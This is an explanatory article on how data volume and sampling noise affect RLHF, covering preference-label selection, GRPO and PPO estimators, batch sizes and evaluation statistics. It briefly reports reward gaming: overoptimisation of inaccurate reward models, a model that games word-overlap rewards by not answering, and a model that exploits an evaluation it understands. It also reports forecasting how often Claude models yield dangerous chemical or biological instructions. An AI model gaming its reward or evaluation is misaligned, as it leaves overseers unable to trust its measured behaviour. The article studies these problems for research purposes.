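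Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater. When labels arrived in large rounds, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, which they count as an equal reduction in labels. They took this figure from the training curve, without a separate test using 40% fewer labels. PILAF's final average reward was −9.80, compared with −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and its KL divergence from the starting model was 25 instead of 35. When labels arrived after every step, the final rewards were almost equal (−4.88 and −4.96), and the main benefit was a smaller divergence, 15 instead of 22.

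### Adaptive and random selection compared

The gain from adaptive selection is easiest to see when the task is only to rank a fixed list. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores. A Swiss tournament, which pairs items with similar records, recovered the scores from fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. The simulation didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would generalise better from pairs chosen this way.

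For language models, the best way to choose pairs of answers to label depends on what the labels will train. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 open models and had a large language model judge one pair per prompt. They used each set of labels to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The figures are gains in benchmark score over the untrained model.

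| Choice of pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One answer that looks strong and one that looks weak | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The widest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

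Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparisons gave the reward model no clear advantage over random pairs, and for DPO it was worse than random. Choosing pairs with wide gaps worked much better, and with DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set of random ones. The saving also depends on the training method, since random pairs did far better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO, though only in large numbers.

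*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent saving. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained by online DPO, where both answers come from the current model. The selection method kept the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. It did not reliably beat random pairs on win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures. With random pairs, Gemma-2B occasionally collapsed, and its benchmark accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points on average under two of the judges, whereas with selected pairs its accuracy stayed almost unchanged.

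The quality of the candidates may explain part of the disagreement. A pool of 30 models contains many uninformative pairs that a good method can avoid, while answers from one current model are more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also drew their answers from one model. But they estimated what the reward model had yet to learn, which unpredictable wording and a wide implicit gap don't measure directly. Gains from other uncertainty estimates have been modest. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives the policy a bonus for answers that past comparisons cover poorly. After three rounds, the model had a win rate of 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for plain DPO. Doubling the weight of the bonus reduced the win rate to 72.4%.

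### Checking only some of the answers

Some tasks have correct answers, but producing an answer key costs money. A cheap substitute is to have the model answer each problem several times and treat the majority answer as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that training on majority answers alone improves a model at first and then makes it worse. When the majority answer is wrong, training rewards it anyway, so the model gives it more often and it is more likely to be the majority again. When they left out the problems with wrong majorities, training stayed stable.

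The CARE method uses human labels for 20% of the problems. One small classifier predicts whether the majority answer to each problem is right, and CARE keeps the answers rated most likely to be right. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates how much a correction would change the training signal. CARE gets human labels for the problems with the largest expected change and drops the rest.

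Suppose five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. If 15 is correct, the majority vote rewards exactly the wrong attempts, and a correction reverses the whole signal. If the correct answer is 20, which no attempt gave, a correction only removes the signal. The first correction counts twice as much as the second by the measure Wang and colleagues use.

They tested three Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

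| Source of the answers used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Majority answers for every problem | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% checked, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, 20% checked | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |

Checking a random 20% of the problems, or those with the most scattered answers, barely helped. Much of CARE's advantage comes from dropping problems. The other selection methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the checked problems and threw away the majority answers. A developer with a small checking budget should therefore be wary of filling in the remaining labels automatically.

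### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The heads of an ensemble can all give similar scores that are wrong. In the design from Asghari and colleagues, every head scores an answer using the same summary, which the shared backbone produces. If the backbone produces nearly the same summary for a correct proof and a subtly flawed one, every head gives the two proofs nearly the same score. The variance is then close to zero, and the algorithm is unlikely to ask a rater about the pair.

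Even with a sound estimate, an algorithm can choose comparisons that do little to reduce its uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse algorithms that favour answers that might have a high value. In their example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The algorithm is unsure how the two poor answers compare with the good one, so it makes both of them more likely. It then draws both answers in each comparison from the resulting policy, so the rater keeps comparing the two poor answers with each other. With rewards capped at 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds.

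Comparing every new answer with one from a fixed starting model doesn't solve this, because if the starting model is poor, labelers almost always prefer the new answer and their labels provide little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero without the exponential delay. Their proof covers a finite list of answers to a single prompt.

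A bias that all raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, is harder to detect. The labels are consistent, so the heads all learn the bias and their predictions on the affected pairs converge. Those pairs no longer count as uncertain, and selection then speeds up learning of the wrong reward.

Oh and colleagues trained policies on labels from a consistently poor judge, in their case a small language model rather than a group of people. The policies often won more than 90% of comparisons judged by that same model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. This happened with both random and selected pairs. To find such an error, a developer needs another source of judgement, such as slow expert review of some pairs. At least some of those pairs should be chosen at random, because choosing them by the ensemble's disagreement would tend to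 miss the errors that its members share.

Using fewer labels also gives each one more influence. A careless rater who supplies 2,000 labels accounts for 1% of a set of 200,000, but 10% of a set of 20,000.

### Many delegated labels or a few examined ones

How developers should prepare depends on how many labels they will eventually need. The 2022 post *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* describes two possibilities. If the number is large, developers will have to delegate the labeling, write training materials, check quality and guard against raters who introduce errors on purpose. If it is small, they can examine every label closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing them.

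Several arguments suggest that a small number of human labels could be enough. Larger models learn more from each example. Careful labels may matter only in the last rounds of training. A capable model could also learn from unlabelled text how people evaluate answers, and would then need only a few labels to identify that evaluation as its goal. On this view, an instruction such as "be intent aligned" contains very little information for a model that already understands it.

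The post also gives reasons to expect a large number. A reward carries little information per attempt. Scaling laws for models trained from scratch have separate terms for model size and data, so a larger model can't fully make up for missing examples. A model that knows exactly how people will evaluate it may find it easier to exploit the evaluation. And as models take on more specialised work, people have more to specify about how models should do it.

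One commenter on the post proposed a target of a few hundred hours of feedback, which any developer could afford. The post's author replied that RLHF already used thousands of hours, and that developers would probably accept spending more than 1% of total training costs on alignment, enough to pay for more than a hundred times as much data. Another commenter objected that labels don't determine how a model generalises, because many policies fit the same labels equally well and some of them behave badly elsewhere. If so, neither careful review nor a larger data set of the same kind is enough to ensure good behaviour.

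Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving, which gets closer to the smaller number but doesn't reach it. At five minutes per comparison, 200,000 labels take about 16,700 hours and 20,000 take about 1,700, roughly one person's working year. A panel that discussed each of the 20,000 for an hour would need about ten working years.

Better selection may not reduce the number of labels that developers collect. In the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in labels raises the win rate more under information-directed exploration than under offline RLHF. If that holds with human raters, additional labels become a better investment, and a developer may choose to buy more of them.

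## Sampling noise when the model generates its own training data

A reward model, or a program that checks answers, can score any number of outputs without more human work, so the number of rollouts limits training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating rollouts took about 80% of the GPU time in its training runs for agents that work in a computer terminal. Because the rollouts come from the model being trained, the sampling noise depends on what the model currently tends to write, and an answer it never writes has no effect on the update.

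### The policy-gradient estimator

The aim is to raise the average reward

J = Σ π(y) · R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, and R(y) is its reward. Changing the parameters changes only the probabilities, so the gradient of J is Σ R(y)·∇π(y). Nobody can sum over every answer, but ∇π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers:

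∇J = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples some rollouts, computes the direction in parameter space that would make each one more likely, multiplies each direction by that rollout's reward and averages the results.

The estimate is unbiased but often very noisy. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and a wrong one otherwise. Then ∇log π is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for a wrong one. If p = ½ and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient estimate is 0.5 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The true gradient and the standard deviation of a single estimate are both 0.25, so the gradient noise scale is 1.

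If 10 is added to both rewards, a right answer gives 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and a wrong one gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25 and the noise scale is 441. RLHF would have this problem because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward, so that each rollout contributes (R(y) − b)·∇log π(y). On average this changes nothing, since

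E[b · ∇log π(y)] = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇(Σ π(y)) = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum has no gradient. The argument requires only that b doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, a baseline of 10.5 makes both answers give exactly 0.25, which removes the noise. This happens only when the two answers are equally likely. With p = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, using the average reward as the baseline lowers the noise scale only from 9 to about 7, because most rollouts fail and the few successes carry nearly all the information whatever the baseline.

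Longer answers also add noise. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a single final reward multiplies the gradient of every token, including those that made no difference. Jang's *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026) splits the variance for T tokens into T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances, so the total could grow with the square of T. Wei and colleagues prove a tighter limit, in which the variance grows at most in proportion to T if the final reward lies between 0 and 1 and the gradients of individual tokens don't grow with length. The limit is tighter because token gradients are uncorrelated with each other.

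Their measurements on two simulated control tasks are close to that. Increasing the number of actions per rollout from 5 to 200, a factor of 40, raised the noise scale from 13 to 533 for balancing a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. Scoring each step would help, because training could then credit a token only with the rewards that come after it. But Jang points out that such scores are hard to get right for language.

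### A critic or a group

Developers usually get their baseline in one of two ways. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished rollout. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

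If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting that mean gives each right answer +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before the division.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that using the group mean as a baseline is harmless, even though the mean includes the rollout it is a baseline for and so seems to break the rule about b. Subtracting the full mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other rollouts, and a slightly larger step size compensates for that constant factor.

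A critic used only as a baseline adds no bias either. PPO usually goes further and replaces part of the actual outcome with the critic's later predictions. Those vary less than real outcomes, but they bring in the critic's errors. Wei and colleagues describe the trade with two numbers: c, the cosine similarity between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, and the noise scale ν. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected similarity to the true gradient is about

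c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 rollouts, PPO reaches 0.57 and GRPO reaches 0.30. With 10,000, PPO reaches 0.80 and GRPO reaches 0.95. The curves cross at 1,500 rollouts, and GRPO stays higher beyond that point because PPO can't exceed 0.8 at any batch size.

Training results followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batches of 4 and 16 rollouts, and GRPO tied or led at 1,024 and 4,096. For the terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 rollouts, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 against 342). The terminal results come from only one training run per setting, though. Wei and colleagues also measured c and ν only in the control tasks,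 so the explanation is less certain for language models than the pattern itself.

### Groups without a signal

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, all G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance of no gradient = p^G + (1 − p)^G

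| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | practically 0 |

As long as the method only subtracts the mean reward, groups that produce no update add variance but no bias. At a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight contain a success, and their larger updates compensate on average for the missing updates from the other groups.

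Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that includes the results of 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of the problems would give no gradient with groups of 8, and 17% with groups of 64. They count 11.2% as giving no gradient at any group size, because the model got all 64 attempts right or none. That figure is probably too high, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail all 64 attempts more often than not.

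Other tasks can be worse. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that only about 20% of prompts gave any signal when they trained models to call software tools.

Partial credit is one way to break ties. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using groups of five. One reward gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, and two others gave credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward did worst with all three random seeds, even when the models were scored on exact matches. The drawback of partial credit is that word overlap is a proxy one step further from the goal. Jayadas and colleagues cite experiments on larger models in which a word-overlap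 reward did worse because the model stopped giving answers.

### Spending rollouts on uncertain prompts

DAPO discards silent groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. On average, this does not change the prompts' relative weights, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. But it takes many more rollouts, 3.5 times as many in a simulation by Bay and Yearick.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, propose Pilot-Commit, a method that uses a small test to find useful prompts. With a budget of 64 rollouts per prompt, it takes three times as many prompts as the batch needs and generates 16 rollouts for each. Prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75% can get another 48. The rest wait for a later pass, except those with only correct pilot answers, which are removed from the pool permanently. Removing them seems safe,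 since 81% of the prompts that the model fully solved in one pass of a GRPO run stayed solved in the next.

The table gives the millions of rollouts each method needed to reach the same accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Rollouts per prompt | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 10.57 | 15.97 | 42.02 |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 2.15 | 4.10 | 4.92 |
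| 8 billion | 16 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 14 billion | 16 | 0.51 | 0.52 | Not reached |

With 16 rollouts per prompt, the pilot uses half the budget and leaves little to redirect. With 64, the saving in time can exceed the saving in rollouts. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Pilot-Commit needed about 175 steps at 299 seconds each, or roughly 15 hours, while GRPO needed 500 steps at 248 seconds each, or roughly 34 hours.

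Part of the saving comes from giving up on hard prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, the prompt has only about a 1% chance of getting the two correct answers it needs from 16 pilot attempts, whereas a full group of 64 would have a 47% chance of containing at least one correct answer. A developer who cares most about the hardest problems may not want this tradeoff.

The prompts with the strongest signal may be the wrong ones to learn from. In *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more rollouts to prompts whose gradients most influence performance on a separate target set, and fewer to prompts that keep producing silent groups. They report higher accuracy and fewer wasted rollouts on six mathematics benchmarks.

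### Rewards that barely separate likely answers

A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but it can give nearly the same score to every answer the model is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of these scores the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

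(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. High accuracy doesn't prevent the slowdown, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can rank them perfectly and still result in slow training.

Reward variance is different from gradient variance, which is the noise in the estimated gradient. Training needs some reward variance, but high gradient variance harms it. Razin and colleagues' proof assumes exact gradients, so it involves no sampling noise, and low reward variance shrinks the true gradient. In the two-answer example with the average reward as baseline, reducing the gap between the rewards from 1 to 0.1 makes both the gradient and its noise ten times smaller. The noise scale therefore stays the same, and a larger batch wouldn't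 fix the slow progress.

To test this, they used one reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together while keeping their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each. Training on the squeezed model, which had a reward variance of 0.11, raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts. For accuracy on the language model's own answers, the correlation was −0.28, though this figure depends heavily on including the squeezed model.

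For roughly the first two passes, training on some inaccurate reward models even raises the true reward more than training on the true reward does. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate model and may fall, as in the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A developer therefore has to check both properties on answers from the model about to be trained, because the same reward model can separate one language model's answers well and barely separate another's. Best-of-N sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it.

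### Lower variance at the price of bias

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts all prompts on a similar scale but also changes the objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the problem and proposed Dr. GRPO, a version without the division.

Bay and Yearick give the exact effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G rollouts are right, the standard deviation is

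σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The size of the update is proportional to σ² without the division and to σ with it. In a group of eight, an even split of successes and failures therefore produces an update 2.3 times as large as a single success does without the division, but only 1.5 times as large with it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the boost for a single success at nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

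For large groups, the method maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate p. This function rises most steeply when p is near 0 or 1. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 56% adds more correct answers than raising it on another from 5% to 10%, but the second improvement increases the arcsine objective by 60% more than the first.

Extra rollouts make this bias larger. On Big-Math, with large groups, the division raises the share of the total gradient that comes from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of 8, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many of these prompts produced no gradient. The reweighting can help. In the same simulation, it brought the hardest quarter of prompts to a 99% success rate, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. But in a real network, improving one prompt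 can hurt another, which the simulation ruled out by giving each prompt its own parameter.

GRPO also divides each rollout's loss by its length. Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token wrong answer, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports the same division in all five open-source PPO programs it examined, although the published PPO formula doesn't contain it. Dr. GRPO removes this step too. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became much shorter and reasoning performance was maintained. Some of the growth in answer length that people had taken as a sign of better reasoning may have come from this bias.

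Clipping introduces another bias. To save rollouts, developers often make several updates with the same batch, so the later updates use answers from a slightly outdated model. They correct for this by multiplying each token's term by the ratio

ρ = (current probability) / (probability when sampled)

If a token's probability has risen from 1% to 50%, it counts 50 times, and a few such tokens can dominate the batch. PPO and GRPO therefore maximise

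min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and clip limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, its gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage whose ratio falls below 1 − ε.

Clipping prevents extreme updates but drops real signal along with the noise. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60% before its gradient stops, but from 1% to only 1.2%, so the limit is tightest in absolute terms for rare tokens. Kim and colleagues follow DAPO in using a looser upper limit of 0.28. Collecting more rollouts doesn't remove the bias, because the rule applies to each token separately. Using fresher rollouts removes it because every ratio is 1 on the first update after sampling, so clipping has no effect.

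### Batch sizes in language-model runs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO. They used 8 rollouts per prompt and 64 to 4,096 prompts per update, and increased the step size with the square root of the batch size.

| Rollouts per update | Rollouts to reach 77% accuracy | Hours |
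|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 rollouts saved time without requiring more data, because the hardware is more efficient when it generates many answers at once. Training with batches larger than that took 1.6 times as many rollouts. The step size mattered as much as the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size from 1,024 without changing the step size, the run needed 67% more rollouts.

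The length of the gradient falls as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, when the gradient consists mostly of noise. From 512 to 8,192 rollouts, the measured length fell with an exponent of −0.47, close to the −0.5 of pure noise. Between the two largest batches it fell by 18%, less than the 29% expected from pure noise. Applying the two-batch formula to those two batches gives a noise scale of about 30,000 rollouts, which predicts an exponent of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured value. This estimate is rough because the gradients come from separate runs with different step sizes. Still, it means that a typical update in these runs was mostly noise, and that training worked because the noise averaged out over many updates.

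In Li and colleagues' experiments, 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each gave about the same learning curve as 64 prompts with 16 each, so learning seems to depend on the total number of rollouts. But they had removed prompts that the model always or never solved and favoured those with success rates near 50%, where the number of rollouts per prompt matters least.

### Answers too rare to appear

If the model gives some answer with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 4,096 rollouts is

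1 − 0.9999^4096 ≈ 34%

About two thirds of such batches contain no example, and it takes about 30,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the batch is spread over many prompts, an answer that fits only one of them is much less likely to appear. Eight rollouts on that prompt have a 0.08% chance of producing it.

Even without sampling noise, a model is slow to learn a good answer that it rarely produces. Razin and colleagues prove that with a suitable reward model, the time to reach a given gain is at most proportional to 1/π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of a sufficiently good answer y. Lowering that probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes the bound a hundred times larger. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on models that already succeed some of the time.

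Rare failures are just as hard to train away. Let p now be the probability of a harmful answer in the two-answer model, with a penalty of 1 each time it occurs. The gradient is −p(1 − p). If training follows it exactly in small steps, 1/p rises by about 1 per unit of training, where the number of units is the step size times the number of updates. Reducing p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 900 units, and reducing it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 9,000 more. Each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before, because the model makes the mistake less often and so gets corrected less often.

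Real networks share parameters between situations, so a penalty for one failure can also suppress similar failures that never appeared in training. It is hard to predict how far this effect extends. A developer who knows about a particular failure can write prompts that provoke it, which makes it appear more often during training and speeds up the correction. Developers can't do this for failures nobody has thought of, and tests of a similar size are likely to miss those failures too.

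## How much evaluation data shows that training has succeeded

To check whether training worked, developers test the model on prompts it did not train on, often by counting how often its answers beat the starting model's. The result is another average over a sample, so the number of prompts limits how small an improvement, or how rare a failure, the test can detect. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not remove errors caused by a biased grader or an unrepresentative set of prompts.

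### The error bar on a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The developer wants to know the score on the whole pool, and the score on n questions estimates it. If every answer is either right or wrong and a share q is right, the standard error is

√(q(1 − q)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

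Suppose a trained model wins on 55% of 1,000 prompts. The standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%. Training very probably helped, but the improvement may be small or large. Halving the width of that interval would take 4,000 prompts.

This interval applies to one finished model. If repeat training runs with different random seeds differ by two points, a developer who wants to know whether a training method works needs more runs, because adding evaluation prompts doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

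### Comparing two models

The number of prompts needed to detect a difference of δ between two models is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where V is the variance, from one prompt to the next, of the difference between the models' scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. Near a success rate of 50%, each model's score has a variance of 0.25. If the models answer separate prompts, the variances add up to 0.5, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 39,000 prompts per model.

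If both models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, so part of the variation cancels in the difference between them. V falls to 0.5 · (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores.

| Difference to detect | Separate prompts, per model | Same prompts, ρ = 0.5 | Same prompts, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 | 20,000 | 7,800 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 2,200 | 870 |
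| 5 points | 1,600 | 780 | 310 |

Randomness in the sampled answers limits how high ρ can go. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a test's questions, one third of the variance in its single-answer scores comes from differences between questions and two thirds from random variation in the answers. Even two identical copies of the model then have a ρ of one third. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the random variation. If two models' underlying success rates have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,600 questions with one answer each, or 1,000 with ten answers each.

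On some multiple-choice tests, the developer can read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, which removes the randomness of sampling answers and cuts the number of questions needed to about 730. Miller sets V to 1/9 and gets 969 for this case, but the stated assumptions give 1/12. The resulting advice that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions is sensible with either value.

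Miller warns against reducing chance variation in scores by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On a true/false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions, its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives the likelier answer and scores 75%, so the score is misleading for a developer who plans to deploy it at the normal temperature.

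Many well-known tests are too small to reliably detect the differences people infer from them. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model beats another by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Even when the models' scores are paired by problem, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −1.0 to 7.2 points, which includes zero.

### Related questions count for less

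All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which takes the usual variance and adds the product of the deviations from the mean score for each pair of related questions.

Correcting for clustered questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.44 points without the correction and 1.34 with it, about three times as large. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions gave about as much precision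 as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

The same thing happens when a developer samples ten answers to each prompt and counts them as ten prompts, or takes many conversations from a few heavy users.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that the whole test is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean test, set

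(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the limit is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs 4.7 million trials with no other failures to reach one in a million. Even a true failure rate of one in a million would mean about 1,000 failures a day for a model that answers a billion queries a day.

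Nobody can read 3 million answers (at a minute each it would take 50,000 hours), so a program usually does the grading. If that program recognises only a share s of the failures, the limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(s · n). A program that catches half of the failures therefore doubles the number of trials needed for the same limit, and one that cannot detect some kind of failure gives no limit on that kind. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone also has to check 3,000 flagged answers before concluding that the test found no failures.

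Repeating prompts doesn't get around the rule. A developer could reach 3 million trials by sampling 1,000 answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and would learn a great deal about those prompts. But if some other prompts trigger the failure every time, the test only bounds their share of all prompts at 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Even a test with no failures can show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one particular output, they compute p from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, they estimate p by sampling a hundred or more answers to the query.

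They convert p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the far tail of such scores follows a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. An invented case in which it halves each time looks like this:

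| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 |

A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures here, and it would not indicate what happens at 100,000 queries.

The main experiment tested four Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

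But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those runs measured the tiny probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

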